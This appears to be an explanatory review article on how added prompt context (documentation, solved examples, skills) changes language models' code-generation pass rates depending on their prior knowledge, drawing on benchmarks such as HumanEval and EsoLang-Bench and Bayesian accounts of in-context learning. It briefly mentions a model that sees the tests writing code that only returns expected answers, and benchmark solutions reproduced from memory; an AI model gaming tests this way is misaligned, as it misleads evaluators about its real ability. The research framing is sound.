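# How Prompt Context Affects Code Generation by Language Models, Depending on What the Model Already Knows

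## What a prompt adds to what a model already knows

In code generation, a language model writes a program from a description of what the program should do. The model draws on its training, which included a great deal of public code and text about code, and on the prompt, the text that accompanies the request. A prompt can be a single sentence, or it can include a library's manual, several solved problems, a page of project rules and the error message from the last attempt.

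Several researchers have suggested that extra material in a prompt helps when the model knows little about the task and does harm when the model knows it well, although one would expect a longer prompt to do at least as well as a shorter one. Testing this requires checking whether the generated programs are correct and separating the prompt's effect from what the model would have managed without it.

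### Setting and scoring a coding task

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small, handwritten Python problems whose design later benchmarks still follow. Each prompt gives the opening line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should return, often with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function, and a script runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

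The tests stay out of the prompt because a model that saw them could write a program that only returns the expected answers. A function usually counts as correct only if it passes every test, as in *MultiPL-E* (2022), which translates two such benchmarks into other programming languages. Earlier work compared the program's text with a reference solution, but programs that look quite different can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that their model's faulty programs often resembled the reference more closely than its working ones did.

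A model's output varies from run to run, so each task has a probability of success rather than a fixed result. For the model that Chen and colleagues trained, the chance that a single program would pass was 0.9 on a function that adds one to every number in a list. It was 0.17 on a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 on one that reverses a simple character-shuffling code. To estimate such chances they generated n programs per task, counted the c that passed, and computed

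pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the probability that at least one of k programs, drawn at random from the n, passes. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. The average of that figure over all tasks is pass@1, or simply the pass rate: the share of tasks that a single generated program solves. Their model reached 28.8%.

*Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) cites an earlier finding that pass rates drop when researchers enlarge the test suites, because some programs that had passed turn out to be wrong. Pass rates from different test suites are therefore hard to compare, and it is safest to compare prompts using the same tests.

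### Bare prompts, rich prompts and lift

A bare prompt contains only the task statement and the required output format. A rich prompt adds context, which can be of several kinds.

Task detail specifies what the program must do, including input formats and edge cases, so that the model has less to guess. Documentation describes the language or library and supplies facts the model may not have learned in training. Solved examples show what a finished answer looks like; researchers call a prompt with such examples "few-shot" and a prompt without them "zero-shot". Standing instructions set conventions or procedures for every task. They may be in a system prompt (text that the model receives before any request), a file of project rules, or a "skill", which is a folder of instructions and scripts that a coding agent can load when a task requires it. Feedback describes how an earlier attempt failed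 so that the model can fix the problem in the next one.

Some of what people add to prompts carries no information about the task. *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (Santana Junior, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) tests fourteen techniques on software engineering tasks. Several of them only change how the model goes about the work, for instance by assigning it the role of a code reviewer or asking it to restate the question first. The paper's code-generation scores measure similarity to a reference text, so they do not show which techniques raise the pass rate.

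Labels such as "zero-shot" can also mislead. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on obscure programming languages, and its "zero-shot" prompt has no solved examples but includes full documentation of the language. Its few-shot result therefore measures what examples add to that documentation, which may be much less than they would add without it.

Lift measures how much added context contributes. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) defines it as r1 − r0, in percentage points, where r1 is the score with the context and r0 is the score without it. Both scores are needed because a high score with the context doesn't show that the context helped. *When Does a Skill Add Value?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time when it has a skill. If it completes one of them 80% of the time without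 the skill and the other 40% of the time, the lifts are zero and 40 points.

An average improvement can hide many individual gains and losses because it reports only the net effect. *The Regression Tax* (2026) compares agents doing office work with and without libraries of skills. The skills turned failure into success in 553 cases and success into failure in 324. The losses cancelled 59% of the gains, but the average alone would show only a modest improvement.

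Lift can also come from a requirement that the task statement omits, rather than from a gap in the model's knowledge. Zhang and Long examined a task that involves computing a distance from earthquake data. Its grading script accepts only answers within 0.01 km of a reference value. Three reasonable ways of measuring the distance to the same earthquake gave about 3,553, 3,878 and 4,153 km. Only the middle one passed, and the map projection used to compute it appears in the skill but not in the task statement. Average scores on this task rose from 3.8% to 71.2% with the skill. Some of that rise may come from the skill's more general advice, but a model could not learn from training which projection produced the reference answer, so a fair bare prompt has to include everything the tests require.

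### Three states of prior knowledge

Prior knowledge, or the prior, is the knowledge a model has from training, before it reads anything in the prompt beyond the task itself. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use stand-ins, the most obvious being the bare pass rate r0.

The prior is shallow when the model has had little relevant training and has no default answer. If it gets the same prompt several times, it produces different attempts, most of them wrong. The prior is strong when the model has had a lot of relevant training and keeps returning to the same answer. That answer may be right, as it usually is for a routine Python function, or wrong.

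Strong but wrong priors are common in programming because libraries change after a model's training ends. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 270 such changes in popular Python libraries. In one of them, SciPy dropped its histogram function and directed users to the NumPy version. A model trained on years of code with the old call will tend to write it. When the prompt held only a short note about the change, about three quarters of the generated programs adopted it, and 42.55% of those ran. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66.36%. The models were fairly weak by current standards, and 97 of the 270 changes were new functions with no old usage to override, so the figures mix wrong priors with shallow ones. Still, they show that putting the right information in a prompt does not guarantee that the model will use it.

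The opposite failure also occurs, when incorrect context leads a model to abandon a correct answer. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on factual questions, both without help and with a document that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, the model switched to the document's answer 61% of the time. When only the document was right, it followed the document 90% of the time. Models were more likely to switch when they had assigned a low probability to their original answer, which is roughly what one would expect of a shallow prior. These are 2024 models and the questions were not about code, so the percentages may not carry over.

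A shallow prior and a strong but wrong one can produce the same low pass rate without added context, but they probably need different prompts. Almost any accurate and relevant information might help a model with a shallow prior, whereas a model with a wrong prior needs an explicit correction that it will follow.

### The hypothesis and two weaker claims

The hypothesis is that the same kind of context improves a model's code when the model's prior knowledge of the task is weak and worsens it when that knowledge is strong. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the added context) depends on the level of another (the prior knowledge). To test for it, researchers can keep the kind of context fixed and vary only the strength of the prior knowledge, either by giving one model familiar and unfamiliar tasks or by giving one task to weaker and stronger models.

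The predicted loss can only appear where the model's strong prior is also correct. If the prior is wrong, the model's pass rate without added context is already close to zero, so adding context can barely lower it.

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) makes the general argument that once a model has learned sound reasoning habits in training, a procedure imposed from outside can interfere with them. It compares such models to human experts, who often do worse when they have to follow explicit rules step by step, although novices benefit from them. *CL4SE* (2026) argues similarly that strong models already have the logic they need for coding tasks, so plain solved examples give them little guidance and may add noise, while examples with explanations can make up for what weaker models lack.

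Educational psychologists have studied the human version for decades and call it the "expertise reversal effect". Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarises a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 studies by Tetzlaff and three co-authors. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with a lot of support than with little (an effect of 0.505 standard deviations), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less with a lot of support than with little (−0.428). This reversal makes the hypothesis about models worth testing but isn't evidence for it, because the studies measured what people learned from a lesson, whereas a coding benchmark measures the program a model writes while the lesson is still in its prompt.

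The hypothesis is easy to confuse with two weaker claims. One is that lift only shrinks as the prior grows, so that extra context eventually neither helps nor harms a model that knows the task. The other is that long prompts are bad in general.

Suppose a model has to write a program that reads a list of daily temperatures and prints the length of the longest run of rising days. It writes the program once in Python and once in Befunge-98, an obscure language in which the program is a two-dimensional grid of characters and execution moves across the grid. The rich prompt adds a manual for the language and three solved problems. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

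| Claim | Befunge-98, bare to rich | Python, bare to rich |
|---|---|---|
| The hypothesis: lift changes sign | 20% to 45% (+25) | 90% to 82% (−8) |
| Lift merely shrinks | 20% to 45% (+25) | 90% to 91% (+1) |
| Long prompts are bad in general | 20% to 12% (−8) | 90% to 82% (−8) |

The gap between the languages is realistic, or possibly too small. Sharma and Chopra gave models the same 80 problems in several languages. The best models solved all of them in Python, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure languages, including Befunge-98.

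The hypothesis differs from the shrinking claim only in the table's Python column, and from the claim about long prompts only in the Befunge column. An experiment can support the hypothesis only if it tests both material the model knows well and material it knows poorly. A study that finds context helped a lot on hard tasks and hardly at all on easy ones has not found a reversal.

In *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) rewrote benchmark problems at many levels of detail. With the most detailed prompts, one mid-sized model's score rose from 66.7% to 96.7% on a set of parallel-programming problems but stayed at about 86% on HumanEval. The method accounts for some of the gain, because the researchers revised the detailed prompts until this same model could solve the problems reliably. Still, the comparison between the original and most detailed prompts is consistent with the claim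 that added detail helps less when the model already knows more, and it shows no loss on either set of problems.

Making a prompt longer can improve the code a model writes. In *PolyCodeEval* (2026), both models compared wrote more correct functions when given related code from the same project, and the paper concludes that the relevance of this context matters as well as its quantity. *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* (2026) reports that, in one set of Java tests, more elaborate system prompts multiplied the odds of a correct program by 2.17 to 5.38, while a fixed set of solved examples lowered results. Both additions make a prompt longer, so length alone cannot explain why one helped and the other hurt.

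Whether lift merely shrinks or changes sign affects how evaluators should prompt a model. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean choosing prompts, tools and procedures to bring out a model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* warns that without elicitation, testers may significantly underestimate a model, and mentions research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. If lift merely shrinks, an evaluator can use the rich prompt for every task, and the only drawback is some extra computation. If lift changes sign, no single prompt will bring out the model's best performance on every task. In the invented example, the bare prompt would understate the model by 25 points in Befunge-98, the rich prompt would understate it by 8 points in Python, and an evaluator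 could not detect either error from the score alone.

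## How prior knowledge of a coding task is measured

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data, and even the full data would not show what a model had retained from it. Researchers therefore estimate prior knowledge indirectly, from how common a programming language is, how new a problem is, or how well the model does without help. These estimates can disagree because they reflect different kinds of knowledge.

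### Language, library, algorithm, problem

A model can use four kinds of prior knowledge in a coding task: knowledge of the programming language, of the libraries the program uses, of the algorithm that solves the problem, and of the problem itself, if its training data included the problem with a solution. A model can know one of these well and another poorly.

*Syntax Without Semantics* (Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a program must count the pairs of numbers in a list that have the same average as the whole list. The obvious algorithm checks every pair. In Python, a model will write it with the built-in `sum` function and two nested `for` loops, a pattern it has seen many times. PyLang, a language the researchers invented, has neither `sum` nor `for` loops, so the program must use the same algorithm but add up the numbers itself and step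 through the pairs with `while` loops and counters. A model can therefore know the algorithm and still write a program that fails. Documentation of PyLang might help it, but a hint about the algorithm would not.

### The bare pass rate

The pass rate under a bare prompt is easy to measure and specific to one model and one task, but it doesn't separate the model's knowledge from the task's difficulty. The model that Chen and colleagues trained almost always succeeded at writing some short Python functions and almost never succeeded at others, even though its knowledge of Python was the same throughout.

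Faulty tasks also distort the rate. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, the model has to write a patch that passes the project's tests. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined 138 failures by its o3 model and attributed 59.4% of them to flawed tests. It also cites Aleithan and colleagues (2024), who found that for 32.67% of successful patches, the issue text or comments already contained the solution. A high score on such a task is weak evidence of prior knowledge, because the supposedly bare prompt included the answer.

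The rate is also noisy when it is based on only a few runs, and it is uninformative near 100%, where a model that barely knows enough scores about the same as one that knows far more. One way to control for difficulty is to keep the problem fixed and change the programming language.

### Counting public code

Sharma and Chopra's EsoLang-Bench sets the same 80 problems in five esoteric languages, which have almost no practical use. They also tested models on these problems in Python and JavaScript. The problems are split into four difficulty tiers of 20. The easiest include adding two integers, and the hardest include finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. The researchers assigned the tiers from language-neutral pseudocode before testing any model.

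Besides Befunge-98, the languages are Brainfuck, which has eight one-character commands that operate on a row of memory cells; Whitespace, in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning; Unlambda, which has no variables and does everything by applying functions to functions; and Shakespeare, whose programs read like plays and set variables through compliments and insults.

Sharma and Chopra used the number of GitHub repositories tagged with each language on 4 May 2026 as a proxy for how much of that language a model had seen in training.

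| Language | Tagged repositories | Best zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, and Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-235B each missed one problem per language. In the esoteric languages, no model solved any problem above the easiest tier, even with solved examples or interpreter feedback. The models could clearly apply the algorithms, since they had just done so in Python.

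The repository counts separate Python from the esoteric languages but are no use for finer distinctions. Brainfuck has about 24 times as many tagged repositories as Befunge-98 but a lower score. The difference in scores means little, because 6.2% is five problems out of 80.

Different ways of counting also give different results. Tagging a repository is optional, and Sharma and Chopra assume that this lowers the count equally for every language. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, instead counted files by extension in an open collection of code. By that measure, Brainfuck is about 100,000 times rarer than Python, compared with about 340 times when counting by tags. Both methods put Python far ahead, but a plot of lift against "amount of training data" would look very different depending on which one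 was used.

A corpus count also assigns every model the same prior knowledge of a language. In *Multi-LCB*, Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on the same contest problems in twelve mainstream languages. GPT-OSS-120B scored 71.1% in Python and 70.5% in Rust, while OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B scored 64.4% and 2.8%. The amount of Rust on the internet is the same for both, so the difference must come from the models and their developers' choice of training data.

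### Rare, or just hard?

One objection to using esoteric languages to test unfamiliarity is that they are awkward by design. Brainfuck's creator, for example, wanted the smallest possible compiler rather than ease of use. If models fail because these languages are intrinsically hard, then comparing Python with Brainfuck compares easy tasks with hard ones and shows little about strong and shallow priors.

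Sharma and Chopra reply with several arguments in an appendix. AI systems can solve much harder problems when the medium is familiar. For example, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Models also remain highly accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. When another group made a task about convex functions steadily deeper, scores fell gradually, whereas on EsoLang-Bench they drop to zero just above the easiest tier. Finally, the type of error changes with the rarity of the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, models mostly write programs that the interpreter accepts, and the most common failure is a wrong output. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of attempts fail before they start running.

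I̶t̶ These arguments vary in strength.

The olympiad results show that models can reason about hard problems, but proving a theorem is a different skill from keeping track of hundreds of memory cells. Results from Ivanova and colleagues show that the Rust argument holds for some models and fails badly for others. The pattern of errors also does not quite follow the repository counts, because Whitespace has more tagged repositories than Befunge-98. Sharma and Chopra name exotic syntax as the more important of two causes in their main text, but give most of the weight to scarcity in the appendix. They concede that settling this would require a controlled experiment, with a synthetic language of matched complexity and varying amounts of exposure in training.

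Their follow-up work with Thorat gave agents the same problems in four of the languages and let them edit files and run code. GPT-5.4 went from 0% to 100% in Whitespace and averaged 99.7% overall, so it was able to solve the problems. In Brainfuck, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs that printed Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 64 to 27. The ban also removed the agents' access to the shell, which may explain some of the drop.

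One example shows why generating the code helped so much. Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand to add two integers, but the program failed. The version that passed was 24,500 bytes long and was generated by a Python script. Much of the difficulty of Brainfuck is evidently bookkeeping, which would burden a model however well it knew the language. The gap between Python and Brainfuck is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of unfamiliarity. The example also shows that an agent with tools can use a language it knows well to make up for limited knowledge of another.

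### A language that no model has seen

PyLang comes closer to a controlled experiment. Its designers wanted a language that was easy to read and absent from all training data. They borrowed the curly braces, semicolons and `function` keyword of C and JavaScript, and left out `for` loops, classes, exception handling and the entire standard library. Anyone using PyLang therefore has to write their own code to sort a list or turn the text "42" into a number.

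The test set has 352 problems, 251 from the contest site Codeforces and 101 from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 87.5% of them in Python and 58.0% in PyLang. GPT 5.4 solved 78.7% and 51.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 85.5% and 46.6%.

The PyLang scores come from a rich prompt that contained the full language specification, snippets of working code and a rule about a form of array indexing that PyLang lacks. With the specification alone, Sonnet 4.5 scored 16.5%. Testing with a bare prompt would be pointless, because a model cannot write in an invented language without a description of it. For such a language, r0 is therefore zero by construction, and every useful score reflects the model together with some documentation.

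To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 lacked knowledge of the algorithm or of the language, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues had another model judge whether it used the same algorithm in both languages. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 50 pairs. Sonnet 4.5 used the same algorithm in Python and PyLang 78.6% of the time, about as often as in Python and Java (80.2%). It had clearly chosen a different algorithm in only 16% of the 112 problems that it solved in Python but failed in PyLang, which indicates that it knew the algorithms well but had only shallow knowledge of PyLang.

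Part of the gap may arise because programs take more work to write in PyLang. If the missing library were the main cause, the gap should be widest on problems that depend on it most. For Sonnet 4.5, the gap was 28.2 points on problems that hardly need the library and 25.8 points on those that need it heavily, although the second figure comes from only 31 problems. For a smaller open model that the researchers had trained on PyLang, the gap did widen, from 13.0 to 35.5 points. Even problems that hardly need the library require loops and input handling, which take more code in PyLang, so the comparison does not fully control for difficulty.

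An invented language can also mislead because a model may have a strong prior about a language that was absent from its training data. Models given PyLang's specification and a list of its restrictions still wrote `for` loops and called built-in functions that PyLang does not have. They defaulted to habits from similar languages that were wrong for PyLang. Similarly, in Whitespace, models wrapped their programs in visible formatting marks even when the prompt told them to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

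### Release dates

A model cannot have been trained on material that appeared after its training ended. Ivanova and colleagues took their problems from LiveCodeBench, which collects contest problems with their release dates so that evaluators can select recent ones. The comparison of Python and Rust above used problems from February to May 2025.

Filtering contest problems by date rules out only prior knowledge of the particular problem. A problem published yesterday may still call for a standard algorithm in a language the model knows very well. The model can therefore have a strong prior on a task it has never seen, and a researcher who treats every new task as unfamiliar will misclassify it.

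Dates can also serve as a proxy for a model's knowledge of libraries and languages. For the library changes that Ashik and colleagues collected, a recent date often means the model's prior is wrong, because it learned the old version. For languages, *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) introduces a benchmark in Cangjie, a statically typed language that Huawei released recently. Cangjie is useful for this purpose because it is a real language that people will use, but it will not stay unfamiliar, since later models can train on whatever its users publish.

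A model's training cutoff is often uncertain, and Ivanova and colleagues had to use estimated dates for the models they tested. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that recent cybersecurity benchmarks showed only limited effects of the cutoff on tasks such as finding and patching vulnerabilities. This could mean that memorised solutions contribute little on those tasks, or that the dates poorly separate what the models have seen from what they have not.

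### Tests for memorised solutions

Other methods look for direct signs that a model has memorised a particular solution. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores over contamination concerns, and that Anthropic left problems that showed signs of memorisation out of its headline figures when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

One method is to ask a model about the solution before it has seen the code. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave models the identifier of a SWE-bench Verified task and a few fragments of the issue, with no access to the repository. Each model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the patch or the tests for more than 18%.

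Naming the right file is weak evidence that a model remembers a task, because the model may know the project well enough to guess. Liang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Cross-Context Verification*, found that models identified the right file up to 76% of the time on the benchmark and up to 53% of the time on material from outside it. The second figure suggests how often models can identify the file from general knowledge of software projects, unless they had seen that material too.

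Researchers can also compare the model's patch with the developers' own, but simple text matching is unreliable. In an example from *PatchBench* (2026), an agent added the same boundary check as the original developers, in the same place and with the same return value, but with a new comment and slightly different error messages. A text comparison would understate the resemblance. A close match can also be misleading, because a small bug may have only one sensible fix, which a competent programmer would find without having seen it. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful refactoring patches with the originals and found no sign of word-for-word copying, but acknowledges that this does not rule out memorisation.

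A more informative test changes the code so that the memorised answer no longer fits. *BenchChecker* describes work in which Kong and colleagues heavily altered the programs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs, and checked whether a model still produced the original patch. A model that does so is probably reproducing it from memory. Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the reference solution, but most commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

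*Cross-Context Verification* proposes a test that needs only the model's answers. It gives the model the same task in several separate sessions, on the theory that the model will repeat a memorised solution but produce varied solutions when it reasons. This theory seems too simple, because a model asked for a routine function may write nearly the same thing every time without having memorised it. Repetition therefore shows that the model has a settled default, but not whether that default was memorised.

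That may be more useful to know for the hypothesis about prompts. Running the tests on each repeated answer would also help distinguish a shallow prior from a strong but wrong one, which a low bare pass rate cannot do.

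## How a model combines the prompt with its prior knowledge

A model can do a task better after reading a few examples or a page of documentation in its prompt, even though reading them doesn't change its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The most developed theory of it treats the prompt as evidence and applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The theory predicts when added context should help and by how much. It also implies that accurate context should rarely do harm, so when such context lowers a pass rate, the drop must have some further cause.

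### The prompt as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model in training has to infer the kind of document, which the paper calls the latent concept.

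Suppose a prompt consists of the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". On this theory, the model has not learned anything new from the two completed lines. They make the biography concept much more probable than its rivals, and in a biography the next word would be a nationality. Formally, the prediction is an average over concepts:

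p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the concepts the model has learned. Examples work through the second factor. Each one adds weight to the concepts that fit it and takes weight from the others, until one concept has nearly all of it.

A prompt made of examples is unlike ordinary text, which doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that predictions still approach the best possible ones as examples are added, provided that the information each example gives about the concept outweighs what is lost in the unnatural transitions between examples. They also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, though reordering the same four examples could change it by 10 to 40 points. In-context learning failed when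 the examples came from concepts outside the training data.

That failure follows from the formula, because a concept with a prior weight of zero keeps a weight of zero whatever the evidence. Yet documentation did teach a model an invented language, PyLang, at least in part, which the formula rules out if taken literally. Perhaps large models have learned a concept as general as "a C-like language with the following rules", which the specification then selects and fills in. Or they may do something beyond selecting among concepts. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later Bayesian accounts, and other researchers have compared in-context learning to a small round of training that happens while the model reads the prompt.

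With only two candidate concepts, Bayes' rule is simplest in odds form. A probability of 95%, for example, means odds of 19 to 1. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times more likely the prompt is under one concept than under the other. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) use the logarithmic form, which adds the logarithms of the old odds and the evidence strength. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve as examples accumulate. They observed such curves in models with about eight billion parameters, whose behaviour changed slowly at first, quickly around 50%, and slowly again near the top.

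### Recognising a task and learning one

If examples mainly help a model select a task it already knows, incorrect answers in those examples should do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this with twelve models on classification and multiple-choice tasks, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labelled "negative", lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points.

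Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most setups, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the label directly. The examples apparently showed the models which answers were allowed, what the inputs looked like and how to format a reply. None of the tasks involved code, and the largest model was the original GPT-3.

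*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that a model uses together when given ordinary examples. Task recognition is identifying a familiar task from what its inputs and outputs look like, then applying prior knowledge. Task learning is picking up a new relation between inputs and outputs from the examples themselves. To isolate recognition, the researchers used random labels, which left no relation to learn. To isolate learning, they replaced each label with a number or letter, chosen anew for each prompt, so that prior knowledge of the labels was useless.

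Recognition worked even in the smallest models and hardly improved with more examples or larger models, while learning improved with both. Pan and colleagues concede that apparent learning might be an elaborate kind of recognition, in which the model matches the examples to some pattern from training. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

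For a routine Python function, a solved example can do little more than help the model recognize the task, which it can usually do from the function's name and description. With Befunge-98, which the model knows less well, it has to learn something new from the examples. This is a reason to expect lift to shrink as prior knowledge grows, but it does not explain why context would do harm.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) shows both abilities in one experiment. Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 examples of addition whose answers followed an altered rule, then scored its replies separately against ordinary addition and the altered rule.

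| Examples in the prompt | Error rate, ordinary addition | Error rate, altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| 1 | 36.2% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 33.9% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 24.4% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 16.8% |

The first two examples followed the altered rule, but they made GPT-4 more likely to use ordinary addition. Ordinary addition has a much stronger prior and roughly fits the examples, so GPT-4 favoured it until there was enough evidence against it. Something similar may happen when a library has changed. One example of the new usage might mainly indicate which library is being used, and so make the old usage more likely.

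### When a few examples raise the error

GPT-3's developers tested it on LAMBADA, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Its accuracy was 76.2% with no examples in the prompt, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. Lin and Lee call this pattern "early ascent" because the error rises before it falls as examples are added.

Lin and Lee's explanation uses an idealised model whose training tasks fall into clusters, each with its own typical inputs and its own typical rule. The examples shift weight between clusters and adjust the rule within each cluster. With only a few examples, the shift between clusters dominates, so the model picks whichever cluster seems closest. If the inputs resemble those of the wrong cluster, its predictions get worse. With more examples, it can fit the rule itself, and the error falls. Lin and Lee proved that the error must rise at first when the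 clusters are tight enough and the wrong rule does worse than the prediction made without examples.

One example is a prompt for translation into Korean, which gives the question "What is the color of apple?" with its translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" GPT-3.5 replied in Korean that bananas are yellow, instead of translating the question. The sample translation in the prompt was correct, but a question about fruit suggests question answering more strongly than translation.

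Xie and colleagues saw the same dip in their artificial data and suspected that the unfamiliar layout of a prompt with examples caused it. Either explanation could account for GPT-3's loss of 3.7 points, and one dataset is not enough to tell which is right. Under both explanations, the loss disappears as more examples are added, so researchers who test only one or two examples could mistake a temporary dip for lasting harm.

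Even examples that are typical of the task may be inefficient. In *Why is prompting hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) used a setting small enough to search every prompt up to a certain length. The predictors had learned from two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 70% of the time. The best prompt for making such a predictor expect the 70% coin is all heads, rather than a typical run with 70% heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.375. Ten heads therefore give odds of about 276,000 to 1, compared with about 340 to 1 for seven heads and three tails.

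For a 60% coin, which was absent from the training data, the best prompt was sometimes shorter than the limit allowed. So the best prompt depends on the training data, which people prompting commercial models cannot see.

### A worked example

Suppose a model must choose between a right and a wrong approach to a programming task, and its program passes the tests exactly when it chooses the right one. The pass rate with the bare prompt is then the prior probability of the right approach. The rich prompt adds documentation that favours the right approach 10 to 1. Suppose also that any long prompt lowers the pass rate by 6 percentage points. All the numbers in this example are invented.

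| Bare pass rate | With accurate evidence, 10 to 1 | Lift | Lift after the 6-point cost | With misleading evidence, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | +29 | +23 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 91% | +41 | +35 | 9% |
| 95% | 99.5% | +4.5 | −1.5 | 66% |

At a bare pass rate of 50%, the odds of passing are 1 to 1, and the evidence raises them to 10 to 1, or 91%. At 95%, the evidence also raises the odds tenfold, from 19 to 1 to 190 to 1, but the pass rate can rise by at most 5 points. After subtracting the fixed penalty, the net effect is +35 points in the first case and −1.5 in the second, so it changes sign as the hypothesis predicts. The net effect is zero at a bare pass rate of about 93%.

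The top row represents a model with a strong but wrong prior. Evidence that would nearly settle the question for an undecided model still leaves this one wrong about two times in three. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise its chance of being right to 84%. This is one reason a short note about a changed library function may not be enough to correct a model.

Lift also peaks at a bare pass rate of about 24%, where the documentation adds 52 points, and is small when the bare pass rate is very low or very high. At a bare pass rate of 1%, the same documentation raises the pass rate to only 9%. A researcher who compared very hard tasks with moderately hard ones could therefore find that context helped more where the model knew more.

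With misleading evidence, the model in the bottom row drops 29 points, from 95% to 66%, while the model in the top row drops less than 5. An experiment with poor context could therefore show large losses on familiar tasks and small ones on unfamiliar tasks, even if the context misled the model equally in both.

### Why accurate evidence should not hurt

In the example, accurate evidence raises the pass rate in every row, and one gain becomes a loss only because of the assumed 6-point penalty. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, base their benchmark for rational behaviour on I. J. Good's (1967) general result that, on average, information does not have negative value to someone who uses it correctly.

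Suppose the documentation points to the right approach 10 times out of 11. A model with no preference should follow it, and will be right 91% of the time. A model that correctly assigns its own approach a 95% chance of being right should keep that approach even when the documentation disagrees, because the chance only falls to 66%. It will be right 95% of the time with or without the documentation, so its lift is zero, as we would expect if lift merely shrinks.

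Evidence from a good source helps on average, but a single piece can still mislead. The average is over the mix of tasks the model expects from its training. Lin and Lee's idealised model uses its examples perfectly and still gets worse at first on tasks that look like other tasks. On a benchmark with many such tasks, accurate examples could lower performance.

In other cases, added context can do harm only if it is inaccurate or misleading, if the model weighs it badly, or if it affects the model in some way other than by informing it.

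### How far models lean on their priors

On simple problems, models weigh evidence fairly well. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) showed models the results of biased coin flips and found that they broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires. Most of the deviations came from poor starting beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026) ran a similar test with 100 flips, shown one per turn. Predictions moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones frequently became overconfident.

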